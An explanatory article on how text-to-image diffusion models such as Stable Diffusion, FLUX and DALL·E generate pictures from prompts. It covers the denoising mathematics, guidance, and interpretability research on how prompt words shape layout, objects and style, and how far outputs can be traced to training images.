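# How text-to-image diffusion models compose a picture from a prompt, and how far the result can be traced to training images

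## What is a text-to-image diffusion model, and what kind of model was DALL·E?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural-network program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts with an image of random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removes the noise a little at a time until a picture remains. The best-known open examples are Stable Diffusion, which appeared in 2022, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 were also diffusion models, but the first DALL·E was not.

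The main component of a diffusion model is the denoiser, a network that takes a noisy image, its noise level and the prompt, and predicts the noise in the image (or, in some models, the clean image). Each use of the denoiser during generation is called a denoising step, and the image is noisiest in the early steps.

A text-to-image model gets all its ability to draw from training on captioned images, often hundreds of millions of them. Training sets the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and nobody writes in rules for fur or perspective. That is why people want to know how the network composes a picture to fit a sentence, and whether they can trace that picture back to the training images behind it.

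### Adding noise and learning to predict it

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the method that most later diffusion models build on. Its models took no prompt and generated images of faces, bedrooms and churches, as well as small pictures of everyday objects.

Training starts by spoiling images. Take a training image x₀, written as a list of pixel values between −1 and 1, and an equally long list ε of random numbers from a normal distribution. The noisy image at level t is

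xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ is a fixed number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels. On their schedule, level 250 mixes the image at 0.72 of its strength with noise at 0.69. By level 500 the proportions are 0.28 and 0.96, and at level 1,000 less than a hundredth of the image's strength remains. The formula goes straight to any level without passing through the ones before it, which keeps training cheap.

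The denoiser receives xₜ and t and gives back a prediction of the noise, e(xₜ, t). The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise:

loss = average of ‖ε − e(xₜ, t)‖²

The error is averaged over training images, noise levels and random samples of noise. Each training step therefore consists of picking an image, a noise level and some noise at random, mixing the noise into the image at that level, measuring the model's error and shifting all the weights slightly to reduce it. A text-to-image model is trained the same way, with the image's caption as an extra input.

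This loss simplifies the one derived from the theory of diffusion models, which gives each noise level its own weight. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights, which improved the FID from 13.51 to 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. Ho and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simpler loss giving less importance to nearly clean images, where the remaining noise is easy to remove, and more to harder cases.

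To minimize squared error, a denoiser must predict the average of the clean pictures that could lie under the noise. When an image is almost all noise, it is compatible with a vast number of pictures, so their average is blurry. With less noise, fewer pictures fit and the estimate is sharper. A model therefore cannot produce a good picture by applying the denoiser once to pure noise and subtracting all the noise it predicts.

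Generation therefore goes in small steps. It starts from random numbers at level 1,000 and applies, over and over,

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · e(xₜ, t)] + σₜ · z

Here αₜ belongs to a single step, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the α's up to level t. Each step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z, except the last step, which adds none. At level 500 the part subtracted is about one hundredth of the prediction. Each step narrows the set of pictures that remain plausible, and the next prediction is an average over the narrower set. Later methods take fewer and larger steps, and some add no fresh noise. Without fresh noise, the starting noise and the prompt determine the final picture, so a researcher can change one thing inside the model, run it again from the same noise and see the effect.

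### The score

Theorists often describe the same procedure in terms of the score, which is the direction in image space in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Formally, the score is the gradient of the log probability density at xₜ. The denoiser's training targets are never probabilities, but its noise prediction amounts to an estimate of the score.

The derivation is short. For one known training image x₀, the noisy versions at level t form a normal distribution with mean √ᾱₜ · x₀ and variance 1 − ᾱₜ. The gradient of its log density is −(xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x₀)/(1 − ᾱₜ), and substituting the noising formula turns this into −ε/√(1 − ᾱₜ). In practice nobody knows which x₀ lies behind a given xₜ, so one has to average over all the candidates, each weighted by how likely it is. That average gives the score of the whole distribution of noisy images. It is also what a squared-error loss trains the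 denoiser to predict. Hence

score(xₜ) ≈ −e(xₜ, t)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)

The minus sign means that removing noise moves the image towards what is more probable given the training data. Ho and colleagues pointed out that their sampling procedure resembles Langevin dynamics, an older technique that draws samples from a distribution by following its gradient towards higher probability and adding random noise at each step.

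### Latents, text encoders and the two designs of denoiser

Running a large network hundreds of times over every pixel of a big picture takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Robin Rombach and colleagues moved the process into a compressed space. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks: one compresses an image into a smaller representation called a latent, and the other restores it. Noising, training and denoising all take place on latents, and the restoring network then turns the finished latent into pixels. Stable Diffusion came out of this work. Its first versions represent a 512 × 512 pixel picture as a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, which is 48 times fewer numbers than the full picture has.

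The prompt must also be converted into numbers. A text encoder splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector per token. Some models use T5, a Google language model trained on text alone. Others use the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which were trained on captioned images to move the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP can therefore also represent a whole caption or image as a single vector, called an embedding, and the dot product of a text embedding and an image embedding indicates how well the two match. Rombach and colleagues fed the encoded text into the denoiser through cross-attention, which lets each part of the image take in information from the text tokens.

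The denoiser has two main designs, the U-Net and the transformer. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages, enlarges it again, and passes fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Early versions of Stable Diffusion also use one. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small square patches, treats each patch as one unit, and uses attention to pass information between them. They used class labels such as "golden retriever" instead of prompts, and found that quality rose steadily with the computation spent per step. According to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), transformers have since replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models.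 FLUX, for example, uses a transformer.

In both designs, the picture passes from layer to layer as activations, the vectors of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. Anyone with the weights can record these vectors, alter them or set them to zero, and see how the picture changes.

### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser that has only learned from captioned images tends to follow a prompt rather loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans presented in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training they replaced the condition (the class label, or in later models the caption) with an empty placeholder in a random share of cases, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. During generation the denoiser runs twice at every step, and the program combines the two predictions:

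e = e(no prompt) + w · [e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts noise of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. With w = 0 the result is 0.20 and the prompt has no effect. With w = 1 it is 0.30, the ordinary prediction. With w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far outside anything the network predicted in either run. (Some papers, *DiffuVST* (2023) among them, write the rule as (1 + w) · e(prompt) − w · e(no prompt). Their w is one lower than the w here, so 6.5 gives the same 0.95.)

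The term in square brackets is the score with the prompt minus the score without it. By Bayes' theorem, this difference equals the gradient of log p(prompt | image), as *VideoEraser* (2025) shows. The gradient points in the direction that makes the noisy image match the prompt better, and guidance pushes the image further that way than the training data alone would warrant. A weight above 1 brings pictures closer to the prompt but makes them less diverse, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes.

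### From DALL·E to DALL·E 2

The first DALL·E, from January 2021, was an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. It generated an image one token at a time, each depending on all the previous ones, as language models generate text. Aditya Ramesh and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021). A separate network compressed each 256 × 256-pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values. The team put up to 256 text tokens in front of these 1,024 image tokens and trained a transformer to predict the whole sequence. To generate an image, the transformer continued the prompt with image tokens, and a decoder then turned the full grid into pixels.

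DALL·E 2 followed in April 2022 and was a diffusion model, or more exactly a chain of four. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, named the design unCLIP because it runs CLIP's image encoder in reverse. The idea is to settle first which CLIP image embedding the picture should have, and then to draw a picture with that embedding. If y is the caption, x the picture and z its CLIP image embedding, then

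P(x | y) = P(z | y) · P(x | z, y)

The equation holds because x fully determines z. A network called the prior supplies the first factor, and the decoder supplies the second.

| Stage | Input | Output | Weights | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | caption and its CLIP text embedding | CLIP image embedding | 1 billion | 64 |
| Decoder | CLIP image embedding and caption | picture, 64 × 64 | 3.5 billion | 250 |
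| First upsampler | picture, 64 × 64 | picture, 256 × 256 | 700 million | 27 |
| Second upsampler | picture, 256 × 256 | picture, 1,024 × 1,024 | 300 million | 15 |

The prior does diffusion on a single vector instead of on an image. It is a transformer whose input is a short sequence: the encoded caption, the CLIP text embedding, the noise level, the noisy image embedding, and a final slot where the network outputs its prediction. Unlike the denoisers of Ho and colleagues, it predicts the clean vector instead of the noise, which worked better here. The program generates two candidate image embeddings and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the text embedding.

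The decoder then starts from noise at 64 × 64 pixels. It is a modified version of GLIDE, OpenAI's earlier text-guided diffusion model. The image embedding is added to the signal for the noise level and also supplied as four extra tokens next to the caption's tokens. To make guidance possible, the team blanked out the embedding in 10% of training cases and the caption in 50%. The upsamplers don't receive the caption, so its words don't directly affect the fine detail. The decoder and upsamplers work directly on pixels, without the autoencoder that Stable Diffusion uses.

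CLIP places text and images in the same space, so the decoder could take the text embedding directly and skip the prior. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by giving text embeddings to a decoder trained on image embeddings. It reached an FID of 16.55, against 7.99 for a small version of the full chain of prior and decoder. A decoder they trained on text embeddings from the start did much better, at 9.16. Human raters preferred the full chain to that decoder 57.0% of the time for realism and 53.1% for fit with the caption. Each figure has a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the full chain may have no advantage in fitting the caption.

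The clearer benefit was variety. When the team increased the guidance in GLIDE, camera angles, colours and sizes became more alike from picture to picture. In unCLIP they did not change, because the embedding had already fixed them and the guidance acted only on the decoder. Raters found unCLIP's pictures more diverse than GLIDE's in 70.5% of comparisons and about equally realistic. However, unCLIP matched captions slightly less well and was more likely to give an object its neighbour's colour.

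The design also let the team examine what a CLIP embedding contains by decoding the same one several times. The resulting pictures shared content and style, such as a painting's clock and its surrealism, but differed in shapes and orientations. The team also rebuilt embeddings from a growing number of principal components, the directions along which embeddings vary most. With few components, the decoder drew what looked like food, perhaps with a container nearby. With more components, it drew tomatoes and a bottle. In another test, they used a photograph of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod". CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.98% confidence, but the decoder still drew apples from the photograph's embedding. So the embedding held information about the object that CLIP's classification did not reflect. OpenAI's researchers could run such tests because they had the weights.

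The model in this paper differs somewhat from the commercial product. Ramesh and colleagues trained its prior, decoder and upsamplers on about 250 million images. They wrote that the commercial version had a modified architecture, longer training, changes to prevent unwanted memorisation, and a larger dataset that OpenAI had filtered for safety and aesthetic quality.

### DALL·E 3 and GPT Image

OpenAI published much less about DALL·E 3 in 2023. Its paper covered one part of the method, in which a separate model wrote long, detailed descriptions of the training images to replace the short and often useless captions found on the web. The paper said little about the design of the image model itself.

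OpenAI no longer offers either model. Its *Deprecations* page set 12 May 2026 as the date for removing both from the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models, and Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) confirmed the removal. The same article gave 30 August as the end date for the last DALL·E tool in ChatGPT.

Their successor is GPT Image, which OpenAI launched in March 2025 as the image generator of its GPT-4o model. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2025) described the new generator as autoregressive, whereas DALL·E was a diffusion model. This is a return, at least in part, to the approach of the first DALL·E. One of OpenAI's sample pictures for the launch shows a whiteboard diagram in which tokens go through a transformer and then through "diffusion" to become pixels, which hints at the design but doesn't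 confirm it. Without access to the model, *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish images made by diffusion decoders from those made by autoregressive ones, and applied it to GPT-4o's output. The results also pointed to a diffusion stage at the end.

OpenAI has disclosed even less about later versions. When it released Images 2.0 in April 2026, it declined to say whether the model uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, contains nothing about the architecture. OpenAI released the latest version, Images 2.6, on 4 November. People make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's image tools, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

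### What closed weights and undisclosed data rule out

OpenAI never released the weights of DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3. It released the first DALL·E's image compressor but not its transformer, so *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a benchmark of food pictures, had to test public imitations of the model instead.

A customer of a closed model sends in a prompt and gets back only a finished picture. The customer can count how often the model draws three cats when the prompt calls for three, but cannot find out where in the network the number three takes effect, because that requires reading the activations during generation and changing or removing some of them.

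Tracing a picture to its training images also requires having those images, or at least knowing which they were, and working out how each one shifted the weights, either from the gradients of the loss or by retraining the model without it. DALL·E's weights and the list of its training images are not public, so an outsider can neither compute the gradients nor repeat the training. An outsider can search the web for a picture that looks like one of DALL·E's, but likeness does not establish that the picture was in the training set, or that the output would have been different without it.

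Companies can also withdraw closed models. OpenAI has withdrawn DALL·E 2 and 3, so even simple tests with new prompts are no longer possible. It will shut down the API version of Images 2.0 on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after its release.

Researchers have therefore turned to models whose weights they can inspect. The early versions of Stable Diffusion have public weights and were trained on data from LAION, a public index of captioned images on the web. FLUX has public weights but no published list of training images, so researchers can study how it works internally but can't trace its outputs to specific training images. The strictest tests of tracing methods require training a model many times on different parts of a dataset, so researchers mostly train their own small models for them.

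## How do the words of a prompt reach the parts of the picture?

The text encoder first turns the words of a prompt, such as "a red dog and a white cat", into vectors, mixing their meanings to some degree. Then, at every denoising step, attention layers update each image patch using those vectors, giving some vectors more weight than others.

### What the text encoder has already combined

A text encoder starts with a fixed vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, the vectors take in information from one another. In T5, a token can receive information from tokens on either side. In CLIP, it receives information only from the tokens before it, so in "red dog" the vector for "dog" can take in information from "red", but not the reverse. Encoders fill up short prompts with padding tokens, which stand for no word. *Padding Tone* (2025) found that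 in some models even these tokens carry content from the prompt or store information during denoising.

To see what a text encoder represents at each layer, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, generated pictures from its intermediate layers. They applied the encoder's final normalisation to a layer's vectors and gave the result to the denoiser in place of the finished encoding. They did this for every fourth layer of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 (a version of CLIP) and DeepFloyd (T5). Human annotators and GPT-4V then recorded what the pictures showed.

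In DeepFloyd, single objects first appeared correctly somewhere between layers 4 and 16, an object with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and two coloured objects only between layers 20 and 24. Earlier pictures often contained the right things but connected them wrongly, which Toker and colleagues call a "bag of concepts". For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the final layer put the cake on the cloud. Rare animals also appeared at later layers than common ones. For rare animals, T5's pictures went from an unspecific animal to a mammal and then to the right species, whereas CLIP's first meaningful picture already looked much like the final one.

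However, a denoiser is trained only on the text encoder's final encodings. If the dog is missing from the picture generated from layer 8, the encoder may already have represented the dog at that layer, but in a form the denoiser can't use.

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, examined the finished encoding instead, mainly in the FLUX-schnell model. They encoded the whole prompt, replaced every vector except those of one word or phrase with padding, generated a picture from the result, and had a vision-language model judge it. Usually one or two tokens held the meaning of the whole expression. For example, T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and "lic" alone produces a picture of a pelican. Removing the tokens that could not produce their item by themselves lowered the share of pictures that failed to match the prompt from 16.5% to 13%.

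Among 15,950 pairs of items, the vector for one item brought the other into the picture in only 11% of cases. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" produced a dog with no green in it. Some of the 11% were errors. For example, in "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a pool table.

Both DeepFloyd and FLUX use T5, so the two results should be consistent. The encoder's last layers seem to supply what the denoiser needs to pair colours with objects, usually without storing the colour in the object's own vector. The denoiser therefore has to do part of the pairing.

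### Cross-attention

In a U-Net such as Stable Diffusion's, the text enters through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies the activation of every image patch by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies every token's vector by two other matrices to get a key and a value. The dot product of a patch's query q with a token's key kⱼ, divided by the square root of their length d, gives a score:

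sⱼ = (q · kⱼ)/√d

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for the patch is the average of the tokens' values vⱼ under those weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)  and  output = Σⱼ wⱼ · vⱼ

Suppose a patch lies where the dog's head is forming, and only three tokens count: "dog" with a score of 2, and "red" and "cat" with 0 each. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the first numbers in the three tokens' values are 10, 0 and −5, the first number in the output is their weighted sum, about 7.3. The layer multiplies the output by one more matrix and uses the result to update the patch's activation.

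A real layer does this several times in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own matrices, so at the same patch one head may give "dog" a high weight while another gives "red" a high weight. Stable Diffusion's U-Net also has self-attention layers, where queries, keys and values all come from image patches. These layers and the convolutions spread information across the picture, so a word can affect patches where its own weight was almost zero.

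The text vectors themselves stay the same in all cross-attention layers and at all steps. The queries change as the picture takes shape.

### Joint attention in diffusion transformers

Some diffusion transformers, such as PixArt-α, keep separate cross-attention layers. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention instead. Text tokens and image patches form one long sequence, and both supply queries, keys and values. With a semicolon for joining two lists, *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives the rule as

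K = [K_text ; K_image],  V = [V_text ; V_image]

The softmax runs over the whole sequence, so words and patches share the same total weight. Adding four image patches with scores of 1 to the example above lowers the weight of "dog" from 0.79 to 0.36. A real picture has far more patches. FLUX.1, for example, divides a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches.

The table of all weights has four parts: text to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the prompt acts on the picture through the part where image queries are compared with text keys. Text queries are also compared with image keys, so information flows from the picture back to the text. The vector for "dog" therefore changes from layer to layer and can pick up what the half-formed picture contains.

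FLUX.1 has 19 dual-stream blocks, which use separate matrices for text and image, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same matrices for both (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

### Heat maps for single words

The attention weights of one token, laid out over the patches, map where that token had the most weight. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined these maps into one heat map per word for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its method, DAAM, enlarges the maps from all layers to the size of the picture and adds them up over layers, heads and denoising steps. To get a sharp outline, it keeps only the pixels that reach a set fraction of the highest value, such as 40%.

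An accurate map for "dog" should cover the dog. Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions and another 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns, then outlined by hand every object named by a countable noun. They scored each map by dividing the area it shared with the outline by the total area the two covered. Over all nouns, DAAM's maps averaged 60.7 out of 100 for the ordinary captions and 58.3 for the swapped ones. Marking the whole picture as the object scored about 20, while CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects, scored 71.6 and 70.9. Human raters judged the maps for other kinds of words, rating those for verbs and adjectives close to "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

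DAAM treats all attention heads alike, although different heads respond to different things. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) reports that selecting heads relevant to the concept produces better maps.

Raw attention maps from FLUX cover only words in the prompt, and adding a word to the prompt just to map it would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in FLUX-schnell by adding separate tokens for concepts such as "dog" or "sky". These tokens receive information from the image patches and from one another but pass none to the patches or the prompt, so the picture stays the same. The method compares attention outputs instead of attention weights. It takes the dot product of each patch's output with each concept's output, applies a softmax, and averages the result over several layers.

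Helbling and colleagues tested this on real photographs, adding noise up to the middle of the noise scale and then running them through FLUX. On 4,276 photographs that mostly show one main object, ConceptAttention reached an overlap of 71.0, compared with 59.9 for FLUX's raw attention maps and 64.6 for DAAM on SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models. The gap was wider on pictures with several kinds of object, where ConceptAttention scored 51.4, the raw maps 27.0 and DAAM 11.0. In the test with one main object, the researchers supplied the object's name, so the test measures how well the method locates an object, not whether it can recognise one.

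### Why a heat map does not show cause

These tests show that attention weights and outputs contain information about where things are in the picture, but not that the word "dog" caused the dog to appear where it did. A patch's query is computed from what the patch already contains, so a patch may give "dog" a high weight because a dog is already forming there.

A high attention weight can have little effect on the picture. The layer multiplies the weight by the token's value, and if that value is small or later layers cancel it, the picture barely changes. A word may also influence the picture in ways the attention map doesn't show, such as through the vectors of other words or the self-attention between patches.

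It is hard to tell which pixels a word affects by changing the word and comparing the pictures. When Tang and colleagues tried this in pilot experiments, even small changes to the input produced very different pictures, so a useful experiment has to hold most of the generation fixed. They also ruled out gradients, because these would need a separate backward pass through the network for every pixel at every step.

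### Changing a word but keeping its map

In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) ran Imagen, a closed Google model, on two prompts from the same starting noise. At each step, they replaced the second run's attention maps with those from the first, but kept the second prompt's values. Each patch therefore gave each word position the same weight as in the first run, but received information from the second prompt.

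Hertz and colleagues generated a picture of a "lemon cake", then replaced "lemon" in the prompt with words for other kinds of cake. When they reused the original picture's attention maps, the new cakes kept its shape and arrangement. When they reused only the starting noise, the structure was completely different. In another test, they changed "bicycle" to "car" but kept the original maps at every step, and the model still drew a bicycle. Keeping the maps for only part of the process let the car take its own shape, since the layout settles in the early steps.

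This is better evidence of cause than a heat map, although it consists mostly of example pictures. The maps are enough to impose a layout, but the layout may not have started with them. In the first run, the maps were computed using queries from the picture, which the starting noise and all the other layers were also shaping.

Tang and colleagues later used the same technique to test adjectives, whose heat maps often spread far beyond the noun. When they kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed, so the broad heat maps matched the adjective's actual effect in that case.

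### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a way to find which layers carry an attribute, such as a style or an object. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from research on language models and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. It takes three runs:

1. The model generates a picture from the intact prompt, say "A house in the style of Van Gogh", and the researchers record its activations.
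2. They add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" and generate again. The style disappears.
3. They repeat the second run, but copy the activations of one layer from the first run at every denoising step. If the style returns, that layer's activations are enough to bring it back.

They repeated the third run for each layer, using hundreds of captions about objects, styles, colours and actions. They scored each picture by how closely it matched the original caption in CLIP's embedding space, and used human ratings of a small set of prompts to set the score above which a layer counted as causal.

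In the U-Net, such layers were scattered over the whole network, with more of them in the half that enlarges the image. Which layers they were depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer, for example, could restore style but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers could not restore any attribute by themselves. In another test, the researchers restored a convolutional layer in the half that shrinks the image and replaced the entire text encoding with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. The right objects still appeared, so the activations at that point already held enough information from the prompt to produce them.

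In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer could restore an attribute, and only at the last token of the name or object. Basu and colleagues checked this by changing one matrix in that layer so that "Van Gogh" had the effect of a neutral phrase, using a formula that takes under a second to solve. This removed the style, while the same edit in any other self-attention layer of the encoder did not. They could also update facts. After an edit for the president of the United States, the pictures' match with Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their match with Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

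But the edit did not remove the concept from the model. The prompt "starry night painting" bypassed the edit for Van Gogh, and the Eiffel Tower still appeared in scenes of Paris after an edit to replace it. So the first layer of the encoder is better described as a step between a name and its appearance than as the place where the model stores that appearance.

### Newer models

Only some models have this single junction. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd. They suggest that it arises only when a single CLIP encoder encodes the prompt.

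They therefore tried a different intervention, LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a neutral prompt, such as one with "in the style of painting", and gives all the others the original prompt with the artist's name. If the style disappears, those few layers were supplying it. The table gives the first layer of the group that controlled each attribute.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
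|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers, a group of three was enough for style and a group of five for objects. In DeepFloyd, an attribute had no fixed location. Depicting the British monarch depended on layers from number 6 on, while depicting the US president depended on layers from number 12 on.

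The earlier finding that most cross-attention layers are not causal came from a different kind of test. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt everywhere and then restores one layer, which has to make up for all the rest. LocoGen changes the prompt in only a few layers. The two results can both hold if a style enters through a few cross-attention layers together and many other layers then work it into the picture.

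Diffusion transformers show a similar mixture. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They first measured how much each text token adds to each patch in a given block:

contribution = ‖Σₕ wₕ · vₕ · Wₕ‖

Here wₕ is the attention weight in head h, vₕ is the token's value and Wₕ is the head's output matrix. Unlike a heat map, this score accounts for the size of the value. It still measures only what goes into a patch, so the researchers checked the highest-scoring blocks by giving them a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert".

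In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, changing the prompt in four of them was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about twelve. In FLUX, famous people, places and copyrighted characters depended on fewer blocks than animals did. To check their method of choosing blocks, Zarei and colleagues also tested every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered a style-similarity score from 0.848 to 0.767, and the six blocks chosen by the attention-based measure lowered it to 0.778. In this comparison, the measure was a good but imperfect guide to which blocks affect style.

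Butt and colleagues set to zero everything that the last dual-stream block in FLUX.1 adds to the image patches. Pictures from prompts about curly hair, facial expressions or seasons then no longer showed the requested attribute, and the 38 blocks that follow did not restore it. The model therefore needs this block for those attributes, but it may also need earlier blocks.

They also found that a few patches received much larger updates from the block than the rest, with the largest 120 to 160 times the median size. When they removed only the largest 1% of updates, the picture and the attribute stayed the same.

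## In what order are layout, objects and style settled?

Layout usually settles in the first steps, the identity and shape of objects in the early and middle steps, and fine texture at the end. Parts of style settle at different times, with the overall look of a picture, such as a sketch or a snowy evening, settling early and the texture of surfaces settling late.

These stages are only a description of a continuous process. The same denoiser runs at every step with the same weights, with no separate modules for layout and texture. Only the noisy image and the noise level change. A feature is "settled" once later changes to the prompt or the noise no longer alter it.

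### Why broad shapes come first

Any picture can be written as a sum of waves of light and dark. A wave's frequency f is the number of cycles that fit across the picture. Low frequencies make up broad areas, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and high frequencies make up edges and hair. In photographs, the power of a frequency (its squared strength) falls on average roughly as C/f², where C is a constant. The noise a diffusion model adds has the same power s² at every frequency, where s is the noise's standard deviation relative to the image. Sander Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, uses these two facts to explain why generation runs from coarse to fine.

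A frequency stands out from the noise when its power is greater:

C/f² > s²,  so  f < √C/s

Suppose that C is 64 and the picture is 256 pixels wide.

| Noise s | Highest visible frequency | Shortest visible wave |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 128 pixels |
| 1 | 8 | 32 pixels |
| 0.25 | 32 | 8 pixels |
| 0.0625 | 128 | 2 pixels |

The denoiser can predict well only the detail that stands out from the noise, and everything finer stays blurred. Halving the noise relative to the image doubles the highest visible frequency. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise-to-signal ratio s falls from about 3.4 at level 500 to 0.96 at level 250, which makes that frequency about 3.6 times higher.

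This rule holds on average, but individual pictures deviate from it, and the boundary between visible and hidden frequencies is gradual. For one set of photographs, Dieleman measured an exponent of 2.45 instead of 2, so halving the noise raises the highest visible frequency by a factor of only 1.76. The argument concerns pixels, while Stable Diffusion works on latents. However, in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same order in the latents of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the lowest fifth of the frequencies recovered faster than the rest.

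A diffusion model can generate good pictures without this coarse-to-fine order. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, matched the noise to the power of each frequency, so that all frequencies disappeared and returned together. They trained small U-Nets without prompts on three image collections, using two noise schedules. With one schedule, the new noise gave a better FID than ordinary noise on all three collections at 1,000 steps, though on one the difference was small (8.56 against 8.62). With the other schedule, the new noise was slightly better on one collection and clearly worse on two. The coarse-to-fine order therefore comes from the combination of ordinary noise and natural images.

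The spectral argument doesn't explain when a picture's subject is settled. A blurred brown shape on grass could become a dog or a calf, and the low frequencies may be nearly the same for both. The argument also predicts gradual change, whereas the class of an object can settle within a narrow range of noise levels.

### How a sample settles on one class

The simplest case has pictures that consist of a single number. Half of the training pictures are cats, with the value −1, and half are dogs, with the value 1. Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, analyse an example of this kind. If z is the noisy value, the best prediction of the clean value is the average of −1 and 1, weighted by how probable each is:

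prediction = tanh(z/s²)  and  score = (prediction − z)/s²

When z = 0.5 and s = 2, the prediction is tanh(0.125), or about 0.12, which corresponds to a 56% chance of a dog. The prediction is lower than z, so the score is negative and points back towards the middle. At s = 0.5 the chance of a dog is 98%. The prediction is tanh(2), or about 0.96, which is higher than z, so the score now points towards the dog.

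The change happens at s = 1. Near the middle, tanh(z/s²) is approximately z/s², which is greater than z only if s is below 1. The distribution of noisy values has one peak, in the middle, above that noise level and two below it. If the classes lie at −m and m, the change happens at s = m, so classes that are further apart separate at higher noise and therefore earlier in generation.

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) compares this to a magnet that cools until its atoms line up in one of many equally possible directions. Small random fluctuations grow and determine the class only around the critical point. Well before it, they die out because the sample returns to the middle, and well after it, the sample returns to the class it is already in.

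A test of this theory used small models without prompts, skipping the noisiest levels and starting generation from pure noise at a later level. When generation started later, picture quality stayed about the same up to a point and then fell sharply, as the theory predicts. But pure noise is the wrong input for those later levels, so quality would have dropped somewhat even if the theory were wrong.

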